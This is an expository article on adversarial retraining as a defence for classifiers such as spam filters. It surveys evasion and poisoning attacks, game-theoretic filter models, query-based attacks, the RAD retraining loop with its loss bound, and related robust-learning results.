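# Adversarial retraining of classifiers against evasion

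## Evasion attacks and how spam filters led to retraining

Adversarial retraining is a way to protect a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, from people who disguise harmful items as harmless ones. The defender generates disguised items that get past the classifier, adds them to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrains the classifier, repeating these steps until they find no new ones. The method is usually considered for spam filters and malware detectors, because spammers and malware authors have a strong incentive to evade them. It grew out of work on spam in the early 2000s.

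A spam filter is a classifier that sorts messages into two categories, malicious (spam) and benign (legitimate mail). Software first converts each message into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the message to the classifier. In the simplest scheme, each position in the list stands for one word of the vocabulary and holds a 1 if the word occurs in the message and a 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its output matches, as closely as possible, the labels in the training data, a set of messages already marked with their correct category. A trained filter can still block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or let spam through, which is a false negative.

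Most training methods assume that future mail will resemble the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that an attacker can easily break this assumption, and they illustrate several ways. In an evasion attack, the classifier stays as it was after training, and the attacker changes a malicious item until the classifier labels it benign. A spammer may, for example, swap common spam words for rarer synonyms until the message gets through. Adversarial retraining is a defence against this kind of attack. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the data on which the classifier trains. In one of the paper's examples, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message containing the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If a filter ignores word order and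 its owner retrains it on the harmless message, it becomes more likely to pass the pitch.

### Innocent words and broken words

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes. During training it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes that word's weight. To judge a new message $x$ it adds the weights up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

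If the total, called the log-odds, exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each category. Its weakness is that it simply adds up the words' scores, so enough innocent words will cancel any number of suspicious ones, even if they are unrelated to the rest of the message.

In *So Far, So Good*, written a year after his essay *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) saw only two ways past a filter like his, adding good words or using fewer bad ones, and reported that spammers were trying both. They pasted in random dictionary words or chunks of books and news articles, and they misspelled telltale words or broke them up with spaces. Neither trick was doing them much good at that point, and Graham's own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Misspelling even backfired. His filter gave "Viagra" a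 spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because he received legitimate mail containing the correct spelling (much of his correspondence was about spam) but none containing the misspelling. A misspelling works only until a few examples reach the training data, so a spammer has to be nearly the first to use it.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that naive Bayes spam filters were quite successful at first, but spammers soon learned to fool them by inserting "non-spam" words and spurious punctuation. When engineers modified the filters to detect these tricks, spammers moved on to new ones. The only remedy in use was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they were designed for drift that occurs independently of the classifier, whereas spam changed in response to it.

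Retraining on fresh mail did not eliminate the need for manual work, partly because retraining adjusts the weights of features the filter already measures, and some tricks move the message out of those features. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers in 2005 began to put their text inside attached images, where filters that counted words could not detect it. Engineers had to devise new measurements at each step. They first used signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. When spammers covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, engineers turned to classifiers trained on visual features.

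### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of this work, though they thought complete automation would never be possible. They described filtering as a game between two players, here the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner receives a utility $U_C(y_C,y)$ whenever the filter gives the label $y_C$ to a message whose true category is $y$, and pays $V_i$ for measuring feature $i$. Measurement costs next to nothing in email, but in a field such as counter-terrorism it can take staff and expensive equipment. The spammer receives $U_A(y_C,y)$, which is positive when spam gets through, and pays $W(x,x')$ for changing message $x$ into $x'$. Writing $C$ for the classifier and $A(x)$ for what the spammer sends in place of $x$, the two expected utilities are

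$$U_C=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-\sum_i V_i\Big]$$

$$U_A=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

where the sum over $V_i$ runs over the features that the filter measures. The spammer has no control over legitimate mail, so $A(x)=x$ for every benign message. The cost $W$ keeps the model sensible, since nobody gains by editing an advertisement until it no longer sells anything.

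The standard game-theoretic solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where each possible alteration costs either one unit or an infinite amount. But finding it requires perfect knowledge of the probability of every message, and in general the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They therefore limited each side to a single move. The owner trains a naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail, the spammer makes the best response to that filter, and the owner makes the best response to that spammer. Each player knows all of the other's costs and utilities. The spammer also knows the original filter exactly, but does not expect the owner to react.

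The spammer's problem starts from the owner's threshold, which depends on how much the owner minds each kind of error. In the spam experiments a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1000. With the mildest of these penalties, blocking pays only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, a log-odds of about 1.7. The gap of a message is its log-odds minus this threshold. To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to make changes that lower the log-odds by at least the gap. Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest result the minimum-cost camouflage. With $\delta_i=1$ for each change made, $\delta_i=0$ for each change not made, and $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which change $i$ lowers the log-odds, the spammer solves

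$$\min\sum_i W_i\,\delta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i \Delta_i\,\delta_i\ \ge\ \text{gap}(x)$$

and uses the answer only if its cost is below the gain from delivery.

In an invented example, a spam message has a log-odds of 3.7 against a threshold of 1.7, so the spammer must close a gap of 2.0, and each added letter costs 0.1. Of the three innocent words available, "conference" would lower the log-odds by 2.1 at a cost of 1.0, "syntax" by 1.5 at a cost of 0.6, and "verb" by 0.4 at a cost of 0.4. "Syntax" lowers the log-odds most per unit of cost, but it leaves a gap of 0.5. Adding "verb" would not close that gap, and adding "conference" would raise the total cost to 1.6. "Conference" alone closes the full gap for 1.0, so adding that one word is the minimum-cost camouflage. A spammer who gains 20 from delivery will use it, while one who gains 0.8 will send the message unchanged. An owner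 who is more reluctant to lose real mail sets a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier. If the owner had set the penalty for blocking legitimate mail at 100, the threshold would be about 3.9 and this spam would have passed unchanged.

Choosing which words to change is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every large case. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log-odds to fixed steps so that dynamic programming could find the answer to any precision they chose. If every change carries the same penalty and the spammer can only add words, the spammer can simply start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

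The owner's reply changes one quantity in naive Bayes, the probability of seeing a given message $x'$ if it is spam. The new value is the total probability of all the original spams that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

In the example, the adversary-aware filter counts the probability of the original spam toward the message containing "conference", so it can block the message even though the message's own log-odds fall below the threshold. Listing every possible original would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues proved results that narrow the search. In practice, a lower bound on the sum was enough.

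With this formula, the filter also lets through messages that plain naive Bayes would block but that a spammer could easily have disguised. The modelled spammer would never send such a message undisguised, so its probability of being spam drops to zero. This rescues legitimate messages that naive Bayes would block by mistake, but it also lets through spam from a real spammer who skips the disguise.

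Dalvi and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of email. Ling-Spam, from a linguistics mailing list, has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, and Email-Data has 642 and 789, respectively. Each delivered spam was worth 20 to the spammer, who could edit messages in three ways: adding up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each; adding words at a cost of 0.1 per character, up to 200 characters; or replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at a cost of 1 each. The results below are for Ling-Spam with a penalty of 10 for each false positive.

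| Spammer's method | Spam missed by naive Bayes (of 481) | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | False positives, naive Bayes | False positives, adversary-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words, cost per word | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added words, cost per character | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

An attack that added twenty words got every spam past the naive Bayes filter. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed one fewer spam than naive Bayes had missed without an attack. Raising the penalty for false positives to 1000 made both filters more lenient (naive Bayes then missed 165 spams without an attack), but the comparison between them changed little. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero.

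These striking results measure how much a filter gains from knowing its opponent, because the spammer in the test followed exactly the strategy that the designers had built into the filter. They don't show how well the filter would work against a real spammer with different costs, different tricks or less patience. Dalvi and colleagues listed incomplete information and imperfect opponents among the problems still to solve.

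They ran one short experiment on longer play, using the word-adding attack on Ling-Spam. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter from its outputs and attacked the copy, and the owner responded with an adversary-aware filter for that attack. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the owner's utility kept alternating between two values because the set of innocent words kept changing. Once the spammer had used a set of innocent words heavily, they were common in spam, and the next model no longer treated them as innocent. The spammer then stopped using them, they disappeared from spam, and one round later they counted as innocent again. Each new model was trained only on the latest batch of mail, so it retained no evidence from earlier batches.

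### Learning about a filter through queries

Real spammers do not have a copy of the filter. Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research therefore thought it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge, and worked out how much a spammer could learn by testing the filter. In their model, which *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls adversarial classifier reverse engineering, the attacker may send any message to a test account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a cost function that measures how far a message departs from the ideal sales pitch. The attacker does not need to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find a message that passes and departs from the ideal pitch little more than necessary.

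For filters that add up word weights, as naive Bayes does, the attacker takes the message that passes and edits it towards the ideal pitch, undoing differences one at a time wherever the result still passes. The attacker also tries replacing two differences with a single new one, and stops when neither kind of edit works. Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of features. This holds even though working out which words matter to the filter is computationally intractable in the worst case.

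They tried it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled themselves. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to predict the labels directly. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, about 14% and 17% above the minimum, and never more than 50% above it. Finding these changes took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required slightly more word changes. The medians exclude the runs that failed at the start, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy, in which the attacker never found a single word that changed a message's classification.

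In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek studied a cruder attack that took less effort. They looked for a list of innocent words that a spammer could add to any message, rather than the best disguise for a single message. They measured each list by the number of words it took to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

Spammers could build some word lists without access to the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, which supports Graham's impression from two years earlier. Spammers had already used random words so often that filters treated them as signs of spam. Common English words worked, but only in lists of about 850 to 2,100. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked best, and a spammer can find them using public text collections and an archive of spam. With the best collection for each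 filter, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

Sending test messages to the filter greatly shortened the lists of good words a spammer needed. John Graham-Cumming had proposed at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference that a spammer could send thousands of messages with a few random words in each and see which arrived. Lowd and Meek observed that the spammer learns very little if the filter blocks them all. They instead began by changing a legitimate message into spam, one word at a time, until the filter's verdict flipped. The resulting message is barely on the spam side of the threshold, so any single dictionary word that tips it back must be a good one. After about 3,100 queries, 59 of the words found this way were enough against naive Bayes, and after about 4,300, 20 were enough against maximum entropy. A longer search for the strongest words took 62,000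 to 69,000 queries and cut the lists to 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same false positive rate, but a spammer could defeat it with nine words. It gave very large weights to more words than naive Bayes did, and a spammer who finds the innocent words with the largest weights needs only a few of them. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that keeps weights small, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

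Lowd and Meek considered possible defences and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web. It could occasionally answer at random to confuse anyone testing it, but they would repeat each test. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge, used an optimal strategy and did not know the filter had changed. The only defence Lowd and Meek had found effective was frequent retraining, so that words "overused by spammers soon cease to be good".

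The experiment behind that advice was small, and they called it preliminary. They took 10,000 test messages and set half aside for retraining. They added random words from a list of 1,000 good ones to each spam message in that half until it got past the filter or they had added 100 words. They then added the 5,000 messages to the original training data, duplicating them to give them more weight, and trained the filters again. Before retraining, the easily found words reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 62.5% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.8%. The strongest words reduced these amounts by 87.2% and 99.9%. After retraining, the filters under attack blocked at most 0.15% less spam than the originals had blocked without an attack, and in three of the four cases they blocked slightly more.

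That result should be discounted somewhat, because Lowd and Meek picked the number of duplicates that performed best on the test messages themselves, which makes the outcome look slightly better than it should. More important, they retrained once and reported no second search for good words against the retrained filter. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to discount a word list included in its training data. The defence also depends on whether a spammer could then find another list just as easily. On that point, Lowd and Meek only assumed, and said they hoped, that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. *Adversarial Learning* ends by raising much the same doubt about whether the knowledge that defeats a classifier today will be of any use tomorrow if its owner retrains it often.

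### Retraining as something to attack

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems by whether they influence the training data, whether they aim to let harmful items in or to cause so many errors that the system becomes useless, and whether they target one particular item or any item that will serve. In this scheme, evasion aims to let harmful items in without influencing the training data, while poisoning is any attack that works through that data. Barreno and colleagues also suggested defences, which they described as speculative, including limiting the classifier's complexity, randomising its boundary, misleading the attacker about its state, and testing it on a set of known intrusions after each training.

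Later authors cite Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper for retraining. For example, *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018) cites it when describing the common practice of adding attacked items to the training data and retraining until convergence. The 2006 paper does not contain this procedure. It summarises Dalvi and colleagues' game as a "learn-adapt-relearn cycle" and lists as an open problem whether game theory might suggest a strategy for secure retraining.

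The paper analyses in detail how retraining can go wrong. Its example is a detector of abnormal network traffic that draws a sphere around the data it has received, accepts whatever falls inside, and retrains only on what it has accepted. An attacker who wants a certain intrusion accepted places harmless-looking points at the edge of the sphere nearest to it. Each retraining then shifts the centre in that direction. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and all later points come from the attacker, moving the sphere by $D$ times its radius takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ planted points. With 1,000 honest points and a distance of three radii, that is about 19,000. The precaution of retraining only on accepted data therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, and a patient attacker can spread the planted points over many retrainings.

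### Relearning after attacks, retraining before them

The word "retraining" covers two practices in this literature. Biggio and Roli call the first reactive: spammers attack, somebody labels the new mail, and the owner retrains the filter on old and new messages together. Graham described this practice, and Lowd and Meek recommended it. In the proactive practice, the designer models the attacker, simulates the attacks that model implies, measures the damage and prepares a countermeasure before the system goes into use. Adversarial retraining is proactive. The defender takes known malicious items, alters them until the current classifier lets them through, and trains on the results. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turned this into a general algorithm, RAD, in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*.

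Lowd and Meek simulated the attack mail in their experiment, but it stood in for mail that users would have labelled after receiving it.

Retraining a filter after new spam appears uses real examples, so nobody has to guess what spammers will do, and the training data includes tricks that no researcher imagined. But every new trick works until enough labelled examples of it have accumulated, and someone has to spend time labelling them. Spammers also write some of the training data, which leaves the filter open to poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) gives figures from two tests in which common words reduced the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

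By generating attacks, a filter's owner can retrain without waiting for real ones to arrive and be labelled. The generated examples need no new labelling, because an altered copy of a known spam is still spam as long as the alteration has not ruined the message. Dalvi and colleagues had also prepared for attacks in advance, but their method changed the probability calculation in naive Bayes and applied only to that classifier. Adding examples to the training data leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so the same procedure can be used with almost any classifier. The protection depends on how the examples are generated. If the generator only adds words, the owner has no particular reason to expect retraining to protect against text hidden in an image, and must still wait for labelled mail containing that attack.

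## The retraining loop and what it guarantees

Ordinary training fits a classifier to items already collected. A defender who generates attacks also wants the classifier to keep working after attackers have studied it and changed their messages. Li and colleagues wrote both aims as formulas, and the guarantee they proved for their algorithm RAD (Retraining with ADversarial Examples) relates the two.

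### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Number the items in the training data by $i$. Each has a feature vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for a malicious item and $-1$ for a benign one. The classifier uses a set of adjustable numbers $\beta$, its parameters, to compute a score $f_\beta(x)$, and it labels $x$ malicious if the score is above zero. A loss function $l$ measures how badly a score fits a label. The hinge loss, for example, is $\max(0,\,1-y f_\beta(x))$. It is zero when the score lies on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. A typical training method looks for the $\beta$ that minimises the regularised empirical risk:

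$$L(\beta)=\sum_i l\big(f_\beta(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\|\beta\|_p^p$$

The last term, the regulariser, penalises large parameters because they often fit chance patterns in the training data. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

To bring in the attacker, Li and colleagues use an attack oracle $O(\beta,x)$, a procedure that takes a classifier and a malicious item and returns the altered item an attacker would send. If no alteration is worth making, it returns $x$ unchanged. The oracle can be a search for the best disguise or a model of how people behave. Adversarial risk is the classifier's loss when every malicious item has first gone through the oracle:

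$$L_A(\beta)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l\big(f_\beta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} l\big(f_\beta(O(\beta,x_i)),+1\big)+\alpha\|\beta\|_p^p$$

The adversarial risk differs from the ordinary risk only in the terms for malicious items, but those terms make the formula much harder to minimise. In the second sum, $\beta$ determines both the score of a message and which message the spammer sends. To compute the adversarial risk of a single candidate classifier, the defender has to solve the attacker's problem for every malicious item. That problem can itself be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The risk can also jump, because a tiny change in one word's weight may make a different word the easiest disguise or leave the spammer with no feasible disguise. Training methods that follow the slope of the risk in small steps work poorly when there are such jumps.

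Minimising adversarial risk is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a classifier first and the attacker responds to it. The owner of a spam filter chooses one that does well against the spammer's response to that same filter. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled only one exchange, in which the spammer responds to the original filter and the owner then responds to that spammer.

### Solving the game directly

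Before RAD, Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, tried to solve the game outright for classifiers that add up feature weights. Their method, SMA (Stackelberg game multi-adversary model), treats each malicious training item as the message a separate attacker would send if there were no filter. It expresses the game as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every attacker and every possible attack, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the attacker uses it. The constraints force each attacker to pick the attack that gets through with the least effort, or to send the original message if even that effort exceeds a budget.

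The full program is far too large to solve. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion feature vectors, and each would need its own constraints. Li and Vorobeychik therefore grouped the malicious items into 100 clusters and treated each cluster's average as one attacker. They also started with a small pool of random attacks rather than every possible attack. They solved the program, computed each attacker's best reply to the resulting classifier, added those replies to the pool, and repeated these steps until the pool stopped changing.

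In their tests, SMA made far fewer errors under attack than a standard support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two categories. SMA also beat two earlier game-based methods. In 2014 they wrote that the shortcuts let the method handle problems of realistic size, but two years later Li and colleagues put its limit at 10 to 30 features, while a spam filter uses thousands. The method is usually called exact, though in the 2014 paper they promised only a locally optimal solution, one that small changes cannot improve.

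Exact methods have since become fast for a narrow version of the game. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study an attacker who wants the score $z$ and pays for moving the feature vector from $x$ to $\hat x$. The attacker minimises $(\beta\cdot\hat x-z)^2+\gamma\|\hat x-x\|^2$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a greater dislike of editing. This inner problem has a solution in closed form, and the score of the altered item is

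$$\beta\cdot\hat x=\frac{\gamma\,(\beta\cdot x)+\|\beta\|^2 z}{\gamma+\|\beta\|^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the unaltered input's score and the score that the attacker wants. The defender can substitute this formula for the inner problem, and a change of variables then turns the rest into a least-squares fit on the surface of a sphere. Wei and colleagues find its global optimum by factorising one matrix in advance and then repeating a few steps that take little computation. The method makes the strong assumptions that both sides measure success by squared error and that the attacker can set every feature to any real number. The second assumption fails for yes/no vectors, in which a word is either present or absent. The general game is still NP-hard.

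### RAD step by step

RAD avoids the two-level problem by repeating two easier tasks: training a classifier as usual and attacking a fixed classifier. It takes the training data $X$ and proceeds as follows.

1. For each malicious item $x_i$, create an empty set $N_i$ to hold altered versions of it.
2. Train the classifier on $X$ and everything in the sets $N_i$, with the altered versions labelled malicious. This gives parameters $\beta$.
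3. Start an empty list called *new*.
4. For each malicious item $x_i$, compute $x'=O(\beta,x_i)$. If $x'$ is not yet in $N_i$, put it in both *new* and $N_i$.
5. If *new* is empty, stop and output $\beta$. Otherwise return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one round. The attack in step 4 always starts from the original item, not an earlier disguise, so the alterations do not accumulate across rounds. The sets $N_i$ only grow.

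Every round except the last adds at least one new vector, so RAD must stop if the number of possible vectors is finite. This limit alone is too large to be useful, since 2,000 yes/no features allow $2^{2000}$ vectors, but RAD needed only 5 to 20 rounds to meet its stopping rule in the experiments of Li and colleagues. With continuous features, RAD may never meet the rule. A defender can then limit the number of rounds or stop when the parameters hardly change, but the guarantee doesn't cover either case.

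In the listing, $N_i$ starts empty, so the first time the oracle returns an item unaltered, RAD treats it as new, adds a duplicate, and runs an extra round. The defender can avoid this by counting the unaltered item as already present, and the proof still works.

### An example with one score

Suppose a filter gives each message a single fixed score. Three legitimate messages score 1, 2 and 3, and two spam messages score 8 and 9. Training puts the boundary halfway between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score, as an SVM would. A spammer can lower a message's score by at most 4, but does so only if that will get the message past the filter, and stops 0.1 below the boundary. The training data already includes the unaltered spam.

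| Round | Boundary | Spam scoring 8 | Spam scoring 9 | Scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 | passes at 5.4 | passes at 5.4 | 5.4 and 5.4 |
| 2 | (3 + 5.4)/2 = 4.2 | passes at 4.1 | cannot go below 5, blocked | 4.1 |
| 3 | (3 + 4.1)/2 = 3.55 | cannot go below 4, blocked | blocked | none |

RAD stops after the third round, and no spam can pass. Retraining only once would have left the boundary at 4.2, which the first spammer can still get under. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, the journal version of the work on SMA and RAD, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) criticize owners of real systems for often adding synthetic attacks and retraining only once.

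The added protection also makes the final filter block a new legitimate message that scores 3.8, which would have passed in either of the first two rounds. A boundary at 3.9 would let this message through and still stop both spam messages, because the first spammer would need a score of 3.8 and could reach only 4. RAD set the boundary lower because the attack at 4.1 stayed in the training data, and the halfway rule placed the boundary midway between that attack and the legitimate mail.

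### The final training loss as a bound

Write $L_N(\beta)$ for the ordinary regularised risk on the enlarged data at the end of the last round:

$$L_N(\beta)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l\big(f_\beta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ \sum_{x\in\{x_i\}\cup N_i} l\big(f_\beta(x),+1\big)+\alpha\|\beta\|_p^p$$

Let $\hat\beta$ be the parameters that RAD outputs. RAD stopped because the oracle returned nothing new, so for every malicious item the best attack against $\hat\beta$, namely $O(\hat\beta,x_i)$, is already in $\{x_i\}\cup N_i$. Its loss is therefore one of the terms in the inner sum for that item. The other terms cannot be negative, so the inner sum is at least as large as the loss on the best attack. The benign items and the regulariser contribute the same amount to $L_N$ and $L_A$. Adding everything up gives

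$$\min_\beta L_A(\beta)\ \le\ L_A(\hat\beta)\ \le\ L_N(\hat\beta)$$

The first inequality holds because no classifier has less adversarial risk than the minimum. The second is the useful one for a filter's owner because it means the loss measured at the end of training is at least as large as the loss that the modelled attackers can cause on the same items. In the example above, the final filter makes no mistakes on the eight scores in its training data, so it makes none under the modelled attacks.

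Li and colleagues state a stronger result, that $\min_\beta L_A(\beta)\le L_N(\beta)$ for every $\beta$, and conclude that retraining minimises an upper bound on the lowest possible adversarial risk. This result requires the last training run to find the global minimum of $L_N$, so that $L_N(\hat\beta)\le L_N(\beta)$ for every $\beta$. Training can find that minimum to any desired precision when the loss is convex and the classifier is linear, but there is usually no such guarantee for neural networks. Even then, the inequality for the particular classifier $\hat\beta$ still holds, because it requires only non-negative losses and a complete set of current attacks.

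The bound can be very loose. A spam message that has collected 15 disguises counts 16 times in the training loss but only once in the adversarial risk. A small final loss implies a low adversarial risk, but a large one may mean only that the filter misclassifies old disguises nobody would now use. The repeated copies also give malicious items more weight in training, which pushes the classifier towards blocking where spam and legitimate mail overlap.

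Li and colleagues warn that the owner forfeits the guarantee by reducing the weight of the added examples, or deleting some, to restore the original proportions of malicious and benign items. Suppose a message has nine disguises, and the owner gives each of the ten versions a weight of one tenth. If the classifier blocks nine versions and passes the one the spammer would now send, the message adds 0.1 to the training loss but 1 to the adversarial risk. If the owner in the earlier example instead deletes the score of 4.1 after the third round and retrains, the boundary returns to 4.2. The filter makes no errors on the remaining data, but the first spammer gets through. The filters in Dalvi and colleagues' longer experiment, trained only on the latest batch of mail, alternated for a similar reason.

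Adversarial training, the most common form of the idea for neural networks, also lacks this guarantee. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) describes the method as alternating between updating the parameters with the attacks held fixed and generating new attacks for the next update. The attacks are out of date once the update that used them is complete, and the method doesn't require the trainer to keep them. Li and Vorobeychik note that the guarantee is lost especially when attacks replace the original examples. RAD can also train by small gradient steps, but it keeps every attack and continues until training has converged.

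### Missed attacks, ties and new mail

The proof compares the training loss with the attacks that the oracle returns. If the oracle uses an approximate search, the bound does not cover a real spammer who finds a better disguise than the search did. Li and colleagues extended the bound to a randomised search by adding a term that grows with the probability of missing the best attack. The extended bound still applies only to the attacker they assumed, and not to spammers who have other aims or make edits that the oracle never tries.

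A subtler gap is that two disguises may serve the spammer equally well while one does more damage to the filter, and an oracle that returns a single answer may return the less damaging one. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of a unique best attack in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. In a pessimistic model, the defender prepares for whichever of the attacker's equally good choices does the most damage. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends this kind of model to spam filtering, using data from four public email collections.

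Even with a perfect oracle, the bound covers only the items in the training set. Li and Vorobeychik call adversarial risk on the training data a proxy for the expected risk on future items, which is what the defender wants to reduce. A flexible enough classifier could memorise every disguise in the data and still miss disguised spam that arrives later. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, wrote that nobody had a formal guarantee that adversarial training would protect against future attacks. Other researchers had already observed that common forms of adversarial training did not protect deep neural networks against such attacks.

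Montasser and colleagues proved guarantees for new data, but for different, more elaborate algorithms. These use a perfect attack oracle, which either certifies that a classifier is right on every permitted alteration of an item or returns one that fools it. They showed that a family of classifiers is learnable with this oracle, whatever alterations the attacker may make, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some member of the family fits them all. The condition is demanding. Even the family of single cutoffs on a continuous score has infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose the next score from the interval where the cutoff could still lie. With scores rounded to 1,000 possible values, the dimension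 is 9. Montasser and colleagues added that their algorithms were perhaps not yet easy to implement.

An earlier result is closer to RAD because it also wraps an existing learning algorithm. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a defender who knows every possible alteration of the training examples can use any ordinary learner to build a robust classifier. The number of training runs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of alterations, but the amount of data needed does not depend on how many alterations there are.

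### An earlier loop that counts only the worst case

Nine years before RAD, Teo, Globerson and colleagues (2007), in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, published a loop that looks almost the same. They wanted classifiers to disregard changes that leave an item's meaning alone, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit or the replacement of "Viagra" by "V1agra". With two categories and the loss they used in their experiments, item $i$ contributes

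$$\max_{s}\ \max\big(0,\ 1-y_i f_\beta(s(x_i))\big)$$

where $s$ runs over the permitted changes. This is the hinge loss on the worst altered version. If the score is linear in the parameters, this loss is convex, so standard solvers can approach the global minimum. The two-level difficulty disappears because the imagined opponent wants precisely what the defender wants to avoid, a large loss. A spammer who also cares about the cost of editing has a separate objective, and the simplification no longer applies.

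Teo and colleagues minimised this loss with column generation, which adds constraints to an optimisation problem only as they become necessary. For each training item, the algorithm finds the permitted change that produces the largest loss. If that loss exceeds the loss from every change already stored for the item by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stores the new change and optimises again. It stops after a full pass in which it stores nothing.

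Li and colleagues deny that this is equivalent to retraining, and the formulas show why. The algorithm counts only the largest loss among the stored versions of an item, however many there are, whereas RAD adds up the losses on all of them. Teo and colleagues' final loss therefore matches their worst-case objective to within the tolerance and avoids the excess weight on malicious items. They also gave a rate of convergence, with running time growing at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, even if the number of possible changes is infinite. Li and colleagues give no comparable rate for RAD.

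In the one-score example, if only spam can change, the worst versions of the two messages score 4 and 5, so column generation moves the boundary from 5.5 straight to 3.5. This boundary too would block the legitimate message at 3.8. Li and Vorobeychik consider the worst-case assumption too conservative, particularly with losses such as the hinge loss. The hinge loss keeps growing after a message has passed the filter, so the imagined opponent keeps making the message look more innocent, regardless of the damage to the sales pitch.

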